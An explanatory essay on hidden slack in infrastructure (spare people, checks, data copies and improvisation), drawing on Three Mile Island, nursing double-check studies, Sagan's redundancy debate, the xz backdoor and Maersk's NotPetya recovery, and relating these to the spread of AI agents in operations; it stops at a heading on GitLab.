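# Hidden Slack in Infrastructure and Its Erosion as AI Agents Automate Operations

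## What slack is and why much of it is undocumented

Slack is a spare resource of any kind (time, people, copies, skills, discretion) that someone can call on when something goes wrong. It is hidden when it is missing from the plans, contracts or risk models of whoever is estimating the risk. Power stations, hospitals, payment networks and cloud services survive some of their errors because of slack that nobody wrote down. Companies have begun to give AI agents parts of their operations, which is the daily work of running, changing, monitoring and repairing a system in use. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks by issuing commands to other systems. The harm from an agent's mistakes depends partly on whether the hidden slack is still there.

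The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, is a well-studied case from long before AI agents. At 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. A relief valve opened to let off pressure, as designed, but then stuck open. A light on the control panel showed that power to the valve had gone off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. They had been trained to avoid overfilling the system, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. Cooling water escaped through the valve for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and over half the core melted.

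The sociologist Charles Perrow writes in *Accidents, Normal* that the whole reactor core could have melted without the insight of a "fresh arrival" about two hours into the accident. It remains uncertain who that was. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) heard that a representative of the reactor's manufacturer had asked by telephone whether a backup valve was shut, and that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested shutting it. One operator testified that the crew shut it because they could think of nothing else to try. If either of the first two accounts is right, the help came from someone who had not spent two hours sharing the crew's mistaken understanding of the plant. Shift changes exist to relieve staff, but they can also provide a second opinion on a diagnosis as a by-product.

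### Definitions

The term "organizational slack" comes from Richard Cyert and James March's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), which treats a firm as a coalition of people who compete with and depend on one another. In *Resilience and lean, just-in-time management*, the sociologist Erhard Friedberg explains their concept of slack as a partly hidden reserve that lets members of the coalition escape some of management's constraints. For example, sections of a factory quietly build up unofficial stockpiles of parts so that a late delivery will not stop their work. The stockpiles also give them some independence from their suppliers and head office.

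A narrower definition makes slack easier to count. *Is slack good or bad for innovation?* (Nohria and Gulati, 1996) defines it as the resources an organization holds above the minimum it needs to produce a given level of output. A bus depot that needs nine mechanics and employs ten has one mechanic of slack. Nohria and Gulati proposed that innovation first rises and then falls as slack grows, because slack encourages experiments but weakens discipline over projects. They tested this in 264 departments of two multinational corporations. Because they studied innovation, their work does not show whether safety follows the same curve. *Cut them some slack*, a 2026 study of hospital staffing, found that even within one industry, the same type of slack had different effects depending on conditions outside the hospital.

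A wider definition, which suits infrastructure better, comes from Tarcisio Saurin, an industrial engineer at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul in Brazil. Saurin works in resilience engineering, the study of how systems gain, keep and lose the ability to cope with surprise. He and his colleagues adopt an older description of slack as a cushion of "actual or potential resources" that helps an organization adapt to pressure. "Potential" resources include things that are in use most of the time. For example, a recovery room that is full of surgical patients on an ordinary day becomes spare capacity once the hospital postpones elective operations. *The role of Slack in Standardized Work* (Fireman, Saurin and Formoso, 2018) makes the same point about building sites, where a cushion need not consist of extra or idle resources.

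### Designed and opportunistic slack

Saurin distinguishes designed slack, whose amount and location are decided in advance with management's support, from opportunistic slack, which staff find or improvise when they need it. A lifebuoy beside a swimming pool is designed slack against drowning. *Slack in the infrastructure of intensive care units* (Marczyk, Saurin and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of opportunistic slack that can serve the same purpose, an inflatable toy that happens to be floating in the pool.

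Their own case was a large private hospital in Brazil during the COVID-19 pandemic. They interviewed 12 staff, studied building plans and consumption records, and compared the rooms with Brazilian regulations, looking only at space, electricity, oxygen and air treatment. They identified 27 instances of slack. The hospital put COVID patients in four purpose-built intensive care units with a total of 48 beds. At the first peak, in April 2020, it added 22 beds by converting a ward for bone marrow patients. At the highest peak, in March and April 2021, it added 30 by converting a surgical recovery room, which alone raised capacity by more than 60 percent. Several signs suggested that conditions were worse in the converted rooms than in the purpose-built units, as is usual with opportunistic slack. The hospital was also richer than most in Brazil, so its reserves are a poor guide to those of the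 average Brazilian hospital.

To put a number on slack, Saurin subtracts what a task needs from what is there:

slack = availability − necessity

Both terms have a value on paper and a value in practice, so Saurin distinguishes slack as imagined, the amount planners believe they have, from slack as done, the amount staff can actually use. Suppose an electricity company rosters six control room operators for a night shift and expects a normal night to need four. Slack as imagined is 6 − 4 = 2. One night, an operator is ill and another is away on a course, which leaves four. A storm then brings down power lines, and the work needs five people. Slack as done is 4 − 5 = −1. The shift is one person short, so somebody improvises or a task waits.

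Plans can also understate the margin. If a roster provides no spare staff but a retired operator lives nearby and answers the phone, the actual margin is larger than the planned one, and the difference is hidden slack.

The amount of slack measured can vary greatly with the definition of "necessity". Marczyk and colleagues measured some kinds of slack against the legal minimum, so a patient room of 19 square meters had 90 percent slack because Brazilian rules imply a minimum of about 10. They also cite a United States minimum of 18 square meters, which would give the same room less than 6 percent. Staff also valued things that floor area doesn't measure, such as a clear view of patients from the nursing station, which let them enter infected rooms less often.

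### Why slack loosens coupling

Perrow's theory of accidents, which grew out of an analysis of Three Mile Island, explains why spare resources matter more in some systems than in others. It rests on two properties. Interactive complexity is the potential for parts of a system to affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Coupling is about how fast and how surely a disturbance travels. Under tight coupling, a disturbance in one part reaches others quickly, with little time or spare resource to stop it. The two properties vary separately, and Perrow sorts whole industries by them:

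| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams | Nuclear plants |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines | Universities |

What Perrow calls a normal accident arises from unforeseen interactions of failures, and it happens only in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. He uses "normal" to mean inherent in the system, and such accidents may be very rare. A dam is tightly coupled, so there is no time to isolate a failure, but the cause is usually comprehensible. A university has many unexpected interactions, but it is loosely coupled enough to find a substitute for an absent teacher and to delay or withdraw a bad decision. At Three Mile Island, four failures coincided. Three had happened before, and operators would have easily handled any one of the four on its own.

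Slack loosens the coupling between parts of a system. A factory with a three-day stock of parts can keep producing when its supplier stops for two days. If the supplier stops for five days, the factory loses two days of production and has three days to look for another source before the loss begins. With no stock, it loses all five days, starting at once. In general, a stock of *s* days reduces the loss from a stoppage of *d* days to *d* − *s* days, or to zero if *s* is larger. Ample separation between aircraft similarly gives air traffic controllers time to correct a mistake.

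According to Perrow, tightly coupled systems have only the buffers and substitutes that designers put there, while loosely coupled systems also have some that are "fortuitously available". This is close to Saurin's contrast between designed and opportunistic slack, and it implies that people have the least slack to improvise with in the systems where failures spread fastest.

### The high-reliability school

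Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied hazardous organizations that seldom failed, which they called high-reliability organizations. *Organizing for Reliability* recounts that the work began with the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. The researchers attributed the good records to technical expertise, constant attention to small problems, a willingness to let the people closest to the work decide in a crisis, and redundancy in equipment and staff. On a carrier, for example, at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft.

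Paul Schulman described kinds of slack that have little to do with stocks or headcount. In a 1993 case study of a nuclear power plant, he argued against the managerial habit of "locking in" performance with detailed rules, formal authority and sharply divided jobs. He argued that reliability came from managing fluctuations in how people worked together, which required conceptual slack and control slack. Conceptual slack is the presence of differing perspectives on the same situation, and control slack is the freedom to act without waiting for permission. In Perrow's account of Three Mile Island, the newcomer supplied conceptual slack that the crew no longer had.

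Control slack has limits that the early studies underplayed. Any sailor on an aircraft carrier, however junior, may abort a landing, which La Porte took as a sign of trust in the front line. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that the sailor can only abort the landing, which is almost always safe because the sky around the carrier is nearly empty. At a busy airport, a pilot who aborts a landing may fly toward an aircraft taking off on a crossing runway, and this has caused near misses. Operators who depart from procedure have prevented some accidents and caused others, and the difference is usually clear only in hindsight.

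### What each side expects from redundancy

The schools disagree most sharply about the effect of adding a backup. High-reliability researchers expect fewer accidents, because a second unit or person takes over when the first one falters. Perrow expects much less benefit in complex, tightly coupled systems, and sometimes harm, because a backup is one more part that can interact with the rest, and people who trust it take more risks. The political scientist Scott Sagan took this argument further.

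The optimistic view assumes that parts fail independently. If each of two parts fails once in 1,000 uses, for unrelated reasons, both fail together once in a million uses. If a tenth of those failures instead come from a cause that disables both parts, both fail together about once in 10,000 uses, a hundred times as often. Engineers call the failure of several safeguards at once for one shared reason a common-cause failure.

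Real cases support Perrow's worry. The joints of the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets had a second rubber seal behind the first. The failure of the first seal led to the failure of the second, and confidence in the pair had helped persuade managers to launch in the cold. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a case in which a safety feature caused an accident even more directly. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

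Leveson and colleagues argue persuasively that the two sides were largely describing different systems. Perrow was concerned with design errors in tightly coupled plants, where a duplicate has the same error. The Berkeley group studied organizations that already had considerable slack. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors with limited, controlled handovers, and the aircraft carriers were on peacetime exercises, when they could delay or divert flights without much consequence. In loosely coupled systems like these, redundancy reduces accidents from random component failures. The good safety records therefore do not refute Perrow. They do not confirm his classification of industries either, because he conceded that he might have inferred some of the coupling from accident rates.

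Opportunistic slack may escape part of Perrow's objection to redundancy, because a colleague who was going to be in the room anyway adds few new connections to the system, unlike an added pump or alarm. This is an inference from his argument, and nobody in this debate tested it.

### Why it stays off the books, and hidden from whom

People who hold slack often have a reason to keep quiet about it. Friedberg describes how managers trained in just-in-time production learned to see reserves as "organizational fat" and sought them out to remove them. A foreman who reports a private stockpile is likely to lose it. Rayo and Saurin (2019) similarly observe in *Making Room for Slack* that others will probably see any fixed buffer of extra resources as waste, and that pressure will build to absorb it into other projects. Jens Rasmussen's model of safety, in which cost pressure pushes work toward the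 edge of what is safe, predicts the same.

Much slack that nobody hides also goes unrecorded, because nobody decided to create it. The bone marrow ward became an intensive care reserve only when someone needed one. Other slack looks too much like ordinary work to be worth writing down. Cook (1998) argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that practitioners create safety from moment to moment by adapting to changing conditions, mostly through normal work that looks straightforward. Perrow came to a related view late in his career. Many computer systems failed at the start of 2000, but the failures stayed isolated, and he took this as evidence that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought. He wrote that researchers had yet to study the paths that engineers never planned but that operators, and even customers, discover.

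The same resource can be designed slack for a vendor and hidden slack for its customer, because the two see different documents. For example, a hosting company may copy its disks every night for its own purposes and promise its customers nothing. The company's engineers have the copies on a schedule, but the customer sees only the contract, which doesn't mention them. If the customer's data vanish, someone judging the loss from the contract would think it permanent, when the copies might reverse it. A customer who learns of the copies may make the opposite mistake and start to rely on them, even though the company can stop making them without telling anyone.

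Slack is different from good luck. In a case Perrow describes, an explosive cloud of vapor drifted over a Florida suburb at night, when no cars were around to ignite it. The absence of cars was luck, because nobody could have called on it. Near misses that end harmlessly through luck or through slack look much alike from the outside, but only slack gives any reason to expect the same outcome next time.

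### Four forms of hidden slack, and what an agent does

An AI agent in operations receives a goal, such as freeing space on a full disk, and credentials for the systems involved. It reads logs, issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next command, until it reaches the goal or hits a limit. Depending on the setup, a person may approve every command, approve only some, or see the outcome afterwards. Any of these commands can be an initiating error, which is the first wrong action or fault, before any safeguard has had a chance to stop it. The absorption of a form of slack is the share of initiating errors that it stops or reverses before serious harm. The nuclear, hospital and naval cases show absorption among people and machines without agents. Most direct evidence about agents comes from small companies and software services, so applying it to power, health, transport or finance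 requires further inference.

Four forms of hidden slack matter most here. Human checks include formal change reviews and the colleague who glances at a screen and asks why a number looks odd. Leftover copies are old backups, retired servers and exported files that nobody got around to removing. Vendor help is work a supplier's staff do beyond the contract, such as restoring a customer's data from an internal backup. Manual work is the ability to carry on by hand when automation stops, using paper charts in a hospital or a telephone in a dispatch center.

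## What human checks catch, and when a second check adds nothing

A second person who reviews a decision may catch an error the first person missed. Hospitals, airlines and software companies rely on this, partly through written procedures and partly through colleagues who happen to be nearby. How much a second check helps depends on how often each person misses errors and whether they tend to miss the same ones.

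### The arithmetic of two checkers

*Double Check on Double Checks* (2019), a Patient Safety Solutions newsletter column on hospital safety, puts the average error rate in checking at about 5 percent. If two checkers each miss 5 percent of errors and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same error 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25 percent, of the time. Out of 10,000 errors, one checker lets through 500 and two let through 25.

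Common causes can defeat two people as well as two machine parts, and engineers use the beta-factor model to allow for them:

joint miss = b × p + ((1 − b) × p)²

Here *p* is the chance that one checker misses an error, and *b*, the beta factor, is the share of those misses whose cause affects both checkers, such as a misprinted label or an error in the dosing table they both consult. The term *b × p* covers these shared misses and is not squared, because a cause that makes one checker miss the error makes the other miss it too. The term (1 − *b*) × *p* covers misses whose cause affects only one checker, such as a moment's inattention. An error gets through this way only if both checkers miss it separately, so the model squares this term.

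With *p* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.2, the shared part is 0.01 and the private part is 0.04² = 0.0016. The total is 1.16 percent, more than four times the figure for independent checkers. The table shows how many errors out of 10,000 get through, assuming a shared cause makes every checker miss the error.

| Share of misses with a common cause (*b*) | Two checkers | Three checkers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | about 1 |
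| 0.2 | 116 | 101 |
| 0.5 | 256 | 250 |
| 1 | 500 | 500 |

At *b* = 0.2, a third checker stops only 15 more errors, and at least 100 will get through however many checkers are added. Halving *b* to 0.1 would reduce the number that get past two checkers to 70. So giving the second checker different information is usually better than hiring a third.

The model holds *p* constant regardless of the number of checkers, but people may check less carefully when they know someone else is also checking.

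### Double-checking in hospitals

Most of the good measurements of human checks come from nurses giving drugs to children, whose doses depend on body weight and are easy to get wrong. Many hospitals require two nurses to check such doses. The second nurse's check is called independent if it is made without seeing or hearing the first nurse's answer, and primed if the second nurse already knows that answer.

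Johanna Westbrook, a health researcher at Macquarie University in Sydney, has led two large studies of double checks in hospitals. In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) uses these studies to argue that hospitals should stop requiring them.

Her team conducted its observational study in 2016 on nine wards of a 340-bed children's hospital in Sydney. Trained observers shadowed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children, and noted how the nurses did each check. A reviewer who did not know which doses the nurses had double-checked then compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts to find errors. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses made an independent check on 36 of these, or 1 percent, and a primed check on 92.5 percent. The rest had an incomplete check or none.

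Compliance therefore looked excellent, but the checks made no detectable difference to errors. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 71 per 100 other doses. These counts are high because they include any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, and most of the errors were not dangerous. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and wards, the odds of an error were 11 percent lower with a double check, but the margin of uncertainty ran from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher. Only 231 doses lacked a full check, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. There were also too few independent checks to show whether they work.

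The results were better when nurses could choose whether to request a double check. Policy made it optional for another 1,577 doses, mostly of less risky medicines, and nurses requested one for 416. These had 29 errors per 100 doses, compared with 37 for doses that one nurse checked alone. Only seven of the optional checks were independent, so primed checks can sometimes help. Less experienced nurses asked more often, which suggests that some were unsure and had a question for their colleague. But the checks were not randomly assigned, and the nurses who asked may have been more careful in other ways.

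Westbrook's team tested independence directly in a randomized trial with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. In 41 two-hour simulations, pairs of nurses prepared medicines in which the researchers had planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes making enforced independent double checks. There were 640 chances to detect an error. The last column below, calculated from the trial's results, shows what two nurses would have caught if their misses had been unrelated.

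| | One nurse | Two nurses, independent check | Two nurses if misses were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |

The second check stopped about a third of the errors that a single nurse would have missed. Among experienced nurses it stopped about half, or a *b* of roughly 0.3. Among less experienced nurses it made no detectable difference, since the apparent fall from 73 to 67 percent was within the range of chance. These nurses caught 26 percent more errors when working alone than when they went first in a pair. Psychologists call this social loafing, a drop in individual effort when people share a task.

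Pairs of nurses caught more planted errors overall than nurses working alone, although Westbrook writes that each nurse was 10 percent less likely to detect them in a pair. The trial supports a narrower conclusion than the headline of her article, that independent checking helps experienced staff and adds about five minutes for each set of medicines. A nurse working alone missed about a third of the planted errors, so the 5 percent in the opening example was very optimistic.

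Second checks seem even less effective in emergencies. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, the nurses' double check could have stopped 29 errors made earlier, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the two nurses discussed the step that was wrong and did not see the problem.

One pediatric intensive care unit in the United States dropped mandatory double checks for high-risk drugs. Westbrook notes that errors, deaths and lengths of stay did not rise over 40 months and 4,417 children. The finding on errors is weaker than it sounds because the unit counted only reported errors, and staff cannot report an error that nobody notices.

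The opposing case is for fewer, better checks. ECRI's *Independent Double Checks* defends manual independent checks of certain high-risk drugs, if hospitals use them "judiciously and properly". It also notes that many practitioners see double checks mainly as a way to share responsibility for safe medication. That would explain why nurses like the practice and why some are less careful during it.

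### Why staff sign for checks they do not make

The Sydney hospital had a detailed written policy, with a flow chart, against nurses sharing their answers. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues, 2024) helps explain why such policies fail. Adam Sutherland, a pediatric pharmacist, spent 230 hours observing three children's wards in the north of England between 2020 and 2022, and the team also interviewed staff and parents.

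All three wards required independent second checks for most medicines, but Sutherland saw very few. One nurse said that usually a colleague holds up the bottle and names the drug and the volume, and the other nurse says yes or no. Telling the second nurse the answer first was the quickest way to get the two signatures the rules required. Sutherland and colleagues call this kind of check "performative at best". When a medication safety officer's team asked the children's service whether it wanted to stop requiring second checks for oral medicines, the service refused at once.

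Staff lacked time and a second nurse to do the check, but some also thought it was pointless. A nurse who had given the same dose for three shifts reasoned that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". This saves effort if Wednesday's dose was right, but if it was wrong, every later shift repeats the error and each signature makes the dose look safer. In the beta-factor model, trust in the previous shift is then a common cause of the nurses' misses.

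One of the hospitals had tried to enforce checks with barcode scanners. Smeared labels would not scan, the printers for patients' wristbands broke down, and other staff borrowed the laptops. Nurses overrode the system and signed by hand.

*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies from several countries and found much the same obstacles: interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and no second nurse to ask. Junior nurses were reluctant to challenge senior ones. Nurses checked more consistently when they thought a drug was dangerous or the calculation was hard. At one British children's hospital, nurses double-checked 11 of 15 steps at least 90 percent of the time, but they independently double-checked the dose calculation, where a second, separate answer would be most useful, less than a third of the time.

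Reminders, training and barcode audits raised compliance in some of the reviewed studies. But Zhao and colleagues point out that studies often measure compliance by whether someone documented a second check. A hospital can therefore raise its compliance figures without catching more errors.

### Three ways redundancy backfires

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan made a broader case against relying on extra people for security. He questioned the rush to add guards at American nuclear sites after the September 11 attacks, arguing that more guards could make the sites less secure through common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

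Common-mode error is another name for common-cause failure. Sagan illustrates it with jet engines, in a passage that appears in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. A spare engine can keep an aircraft flying, but any engine can also explode and destroy the others. He assumes that 40 percent of engine failures are of this destructive kind. Suppose also, to make the numbers easy to see, that each engine has an absurdly high 10 percent chance of failing on a flight. An aircraft with *n* engines is then lost with probability

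1 − 0.96ⁿ + 0.06ⁿ

The 0.96 is the chance that an engine does not fail destructively, and the 0.06 is the chance that it fails harmlessly. The resulting risk is 10 percent with one engine, 8.2 percent with two, 11.5 percent with three and 15.1 percent with four, so two engines are safest. According to Sagan, Boeing used this type of analysis when it gave the 777 two engines instead of three or more.

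Each added engine brings a new way to destroy the whole aircraft, whereas extra checkers in the beta-factor model may be useless but never do harm. Similarly, an added guard may work for the attackers. A second checker seldom poses so direct a threat, although one who wrongly reassures a worried colleague comes close.

People shirk because, unlike pumps, they know that they have a backup. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed on its return to Earth, apparently because switches had been installed upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, and Norman, a specialist in design and psychology, suspects that the error survived partly because there were so many of them. The case doesn't show whether he is right, because if the reviewers all worked from the same mistaken drawing, they would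 have missed the error however hard they tried.

Overcompensation means taking more risk because a safeguard exists, as NASA's managers did with the paired seals on Challenger. Sagan gives the example of child-resistant caps on aspirin bottles. He writes that child poisonings rose after laws required the caps, because parents began leaving the bottles outside the medicine cabinet.

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, accepted that guards affect one another's performance but objected that Sagan had assumed how strongly. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, reworked the shirking example. Sagan had started with a guard who is 75 percent effective and subtracted 15 percentage points from every guard's effectiveness each time another joined. Bunn instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by a fixed fraction. If each of *n* guards has effectiveness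 *e*, the group's effectiveness is 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which gives these results:

| Guards | Subtract 15 points per extra guard (Sagan) | Multiply by 0.85 (Bunn) | Multiply by 0.95 (Bunn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, a third guard already does slight harm and six guards are worthless, whereas under Bunn's, shirking wastes effort but never makes the group's protection collapse. Bunn thought his version more plausible because facilities around the world employ large guard forces, but there was no public data to show which assumption was right. He also argued that larger forces might help because guards who expect to be overwhelmed say they would run, and because a larger force has enough people to require that nobody performs a critical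 task alone. He proposed measuring the effect in exercises with mock attackers, but warned that guards who know they are being tested are less likely to shirk.

The nursing trial measured this in another field. It found shirking, the strength of which varied with experience, so a single curve probably won't hold even within one profession.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulates all three of Sagan's mechanisms with managers who keep hiring guards until a site seems secure. Only common-mode error made security fall. As the force grew beyond what managers could supervise, more infiltrators got in, and managers responded by hiring still more guards. Shirking alone wasted money, though it made the infiltration problem worse. Overcompensation alone did not backfire either, but it led managers to take on more risky facilities until a few infiltrators could do serious damage.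 When supervision grew along with the force, security reached its target.

The result on shirking depends on what Ghaffarzadegan assumed about it. In an earlier version of the model, each guard's effectiveness falls to 70 percent when there are 20 percent more guards than necessary, and levels off at 55 percent when there are twice as many. A site that needs ten guards and has twelve gets the work of 8.4 attentive guards, and would need about 18 to get the work of ten. Because effectiveness never falls below 55 percent, hiring enough guards always makes up the loss. If it had fallen toward zero, as in Sagan's example, shirking alone could have made the policy fail. The simulation shows clearly how the mechanisms combine, but it does not measure how strong they really are, which was Bunn's question.

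### Noticing that nobody was assigned to do

Some of the most valuable checks are not part of any procedure. In early 2024 Andres Freund, a software engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, noticed that logins through ssh, the standard program for controlling servers remotely, were using too much processor time on some of his machines. The machines ran a development version of Debian, a widely used form of the Linux operating system. He had also seen errors from valgrind, a tool that looks for memory faults in programs. Both symptoms involved liblzma, part of the xz file-compression package.

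Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that he first thought someone had tampered with Debian's copy of xz, but then found a backdoor in the xz project's own releases, which supplied many other systems. He published his findings on a security mailing list on March 29, 2024. In a follow-up that day, he quoted another list member's thanks to the many people who had helped.

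Part of the backdoor was in the packaged release files but not in the project's public code repository. Any number of people could have reviewed the repository without finding that part, because they would all have had the same incomplete evidence. Freund started from how the computer behaved, so he did not share their blind spot, and his *b* in the earlier formula was low. He also had the skill to follow up a small oddity, access to the source code, and enough free time to pursue a problem outside his job. All three are slack, and a company that depended on xz would have included none of them in its risk model.

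The case shows that someone who wasn't assigned to look for a problem can notice it and stop a very serious error, but not how often this happens. Freund is famous because he succeeded, and nobody has counted the people who saw the same slow logins and ignored them, or the backdoors that remain undiscovered.

Hospitals have less dramatic examples. On one of the English wards, a child was admitted on warfarin, a blood thinner that needs careful monitoring, and no one on the ward had the experience to manage it. The child's parent supplied full treatment records and did all the testing. A consultant told Sutherland and colleagues about a patient who had a bad drug reaction for three days before a pharmacist arrived on the Monday and recognized it. Like the newcomer at Three Mile Island, the pharmacist had not been working from the first diagnosis. Delays like this are typical when nobody has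 scheduled the help.

Aviation gives some idea of how much of this work goes unrecorded. NASA researchers have drawn attention to an estimate, based on observers riding in cockpits, that crews deal with an aircraft malfunction on about one in five ordinary flights. Most of those malfunctions are minor, and many would have ended harmlessly without intervention, so the figure doesn't measure how many accidents crews prevented. Handling malfunctions is part of a pilot's job, unlike Freund's work on xz, but anyone who estimates risk from accident records alone still misses most of it. Those records include the rare flights on which pilots make things worse but leave out nearly all the flights on which they put things right.

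### Which checks to count as slack

A check is real slack if more errors would get through without it. The primed double check of a routine dose mostly fails this test, so it is slack as imagined, even though nurses at the Sydney hospital spend about 133 hours a day on it. A risk model that assumes two nurses together miss 0.25 percent of errors could understate the miss rate by a factor of 20 if one nurse has simply agreed with the other.

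Independent checks by experienced staff add protection, though less than multiplying the checkers' miss rates would suggest. Checks that people request because they are unsure probably add protection too. Both depend on a second person who has time to look and enough standing to disagree. When someone who wasn't assigned to check notices a problem using different evidence, that can be more valuable than either kind of check. But it can't be guaranteed, and a risk model should not give it a fixed percentage.

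These conclusions rest mainly on evidence from hospital wards. Applying them to a power company's control room or a bank's payments desk is an inference, but a reasonable one for routine work, because haste, familiarity and deference to senior colleagues occur outside nursing too. An operator who confirms a switching order that a colleague has just read aloud is making a primed check. The beta-factor formula is the same for people and machines, so it applies equally to AI models that share errors and to people who review AI-written code.

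A company that abolishes a mandatory sign-off can see in its procedures what it has given up, which may be very little. Moving an experienced engineer to another team also removes a check, but the procedures stay the same, and the loss may not show until something odd happens and nobody looks into it.

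## Leftover copies of data and systems

Copies of data let staff undo harm that checks failed to prevent. Most organizations keep official copies of important data, such as a second server that mirrors the first or a nightly backup. Many also have leftover copies that nobody manages, such as an old disk in a cupboard. These sometimes survive when an organization loses every official copy.

Official copies are vulnerable because they are connected to the system they protect. A mirror server repeats every change on the live one, including deletions. Backup software needs permission to read the live system and delete its own old files, and one administrator's account often controls both the system and the backups. Malware, a tired engineer or an AI agent with access to that account can erase the backups along with the original. A leftover copy may survive because no command or schedule refers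 to it and no password gives access to it.

### How a power cut helped Maersk

A. P. Moller-Maersk, a Danish company that carries about a fifth of global shipments, lost most of its computers to the NotPetya malware in June 2017. The infection came through M.E.Doc, a program that companies used to file taxes in Ukraine, and spread from a Maersk office in Odessa. NotPetya scrambled the part of each disk that a computer needs to start, although it looked like ransomware.

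Andrew Powell, who became Maersk's security chief the following year, said most of the damage happened within seven minutes (Dark Reading, *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms*). Adam Banks, who led the response, ordered staff to shut down the whole network, which he recalled took six to eight hours (Infosecurity Magazine, *#Infosec2025*, 2025). Eight of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office still worked.

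The worst loss was the domain controllers. A domain controller is a server that holds a map of a company's network and controls which users can access which systems. Maersk could not properly restart the rest of its network without one. Bekker's *Inside a Domain Controller Nightmare* quotes journalist Andy Greenberg's account in Wired of how the company had protected them. About 150 controllers constantly synchronized their data, so any one could replace another. This protected against a broken disk or a fire in one office, but the controllers had no other backup, and NotPetya wiped every one that was online. Staff found backups of almost all the other servers, three to seven days old, but these were hard to use at first because their index was on an infected machine.

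Staff at a recovery center near London telephoned hundreds of administrators around the world. They eventually found one intact controller in West Africa, which a power cut had disconnected before the malware reached it. The local administrator removed the hard drive, and Maersk sent its corporate jet to collect the administrator and the drive. Rebuilding the directory took nine days, and the business took three months to come fully back online. Banks estimated that the drive had saved up to four weeks. He put the cost of the attack and recovery at $700 million, though earlier reports put it at $250 million to $300 million.

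Greenberg's article places the controller in Ghana, but Powell and Banks both said it was in Lagos, Nigeria. Lagos seems more likely because Banks ran the recovery, although he was speaking eight years later and Powell had joined after the attack. The accounts agree about the power cut and its effect.

The disconnected server was slack because staff could look for it and use it, even though the power cut was luck. They also needed working telephones and a local administrator who could remove the drive without damaging it.

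### The limit on copies under one authority

A simple model shows why 150 synchronized servers gave less protection than their number suggests. Suppose that one authority, such as an administrator's account, can destroy every managed copy, and that this happens with probability *r* over some period. Each managed copy may also fail for its own reasons, with probability *f*. With *n* managed copies, counting the live system as one, the chance of losing everything is

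total loss = r + (1 − r) × fⁿ

Adding copies shrinks the second term quickly but leaves *r* unchanged, so the total can never fall below *r*. Shared causes create the same obstacle for people who check each other's work.

If there is also one copy outside that authority, with probability *u* of being usable when someone needs it, the data are lost only if this copy fails too. The whole expression is therefore multiplied by 1 − *u*, so a copy with an even chance of being usable halves the risk. The table uses *r* = 2 percent and assumes that *f* is 5 percent.

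| Managed copies | No outside copy | One outside copy with an even chance of working |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.90% | 3.45% |
| 2 | 2.25% | 1.12% |
| 3 | 2.01% | 1.01% |
| 10 | 2.00% | 1.00% |

Going from three managed copies to ten lowers the risk by about 0.01 percentage points, while adding an old disk that works half the time lowers it by 1 percentage point.

In the model, whatever destroys the managed copies has no effect on the outside one. If the same malware can reach the old disk, or the person who deletes the backups also clears out the cupboard, *u* falls when the outside copy is needed. A deliberate outside copy gives much better protection than a leftover. If a second authority with its own 2 percent risk controls a reliable copy, and nobody holds both sets of credentials, the chance of losing everything is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04 percent. A supplier's copies, such as a snapshot held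 by Amazon Web Services or the hosting company Railway's disaster backups, may be outside the customer's authority, but they are still under the supplier's.

Maersk's surviving controller was a managed copy that the power cut had temporarily taken offline. Such accidents are more likely to help a large network. As a hypothetical example, suppose each of 150 controllers is off for 44 hours a year, or 0.5 percent of the time, and the outages are unrelated. The chance that at least one is off at any given moment is 1 − 0.995¹⁵⁰, or 53 percent. If better power supplies reduce the outages to 4.4 hours a year, the chance falls to 7 percent. More reliable power, though desirable, can therefore remove a protection that nobody planned.

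### GitLab's test copy

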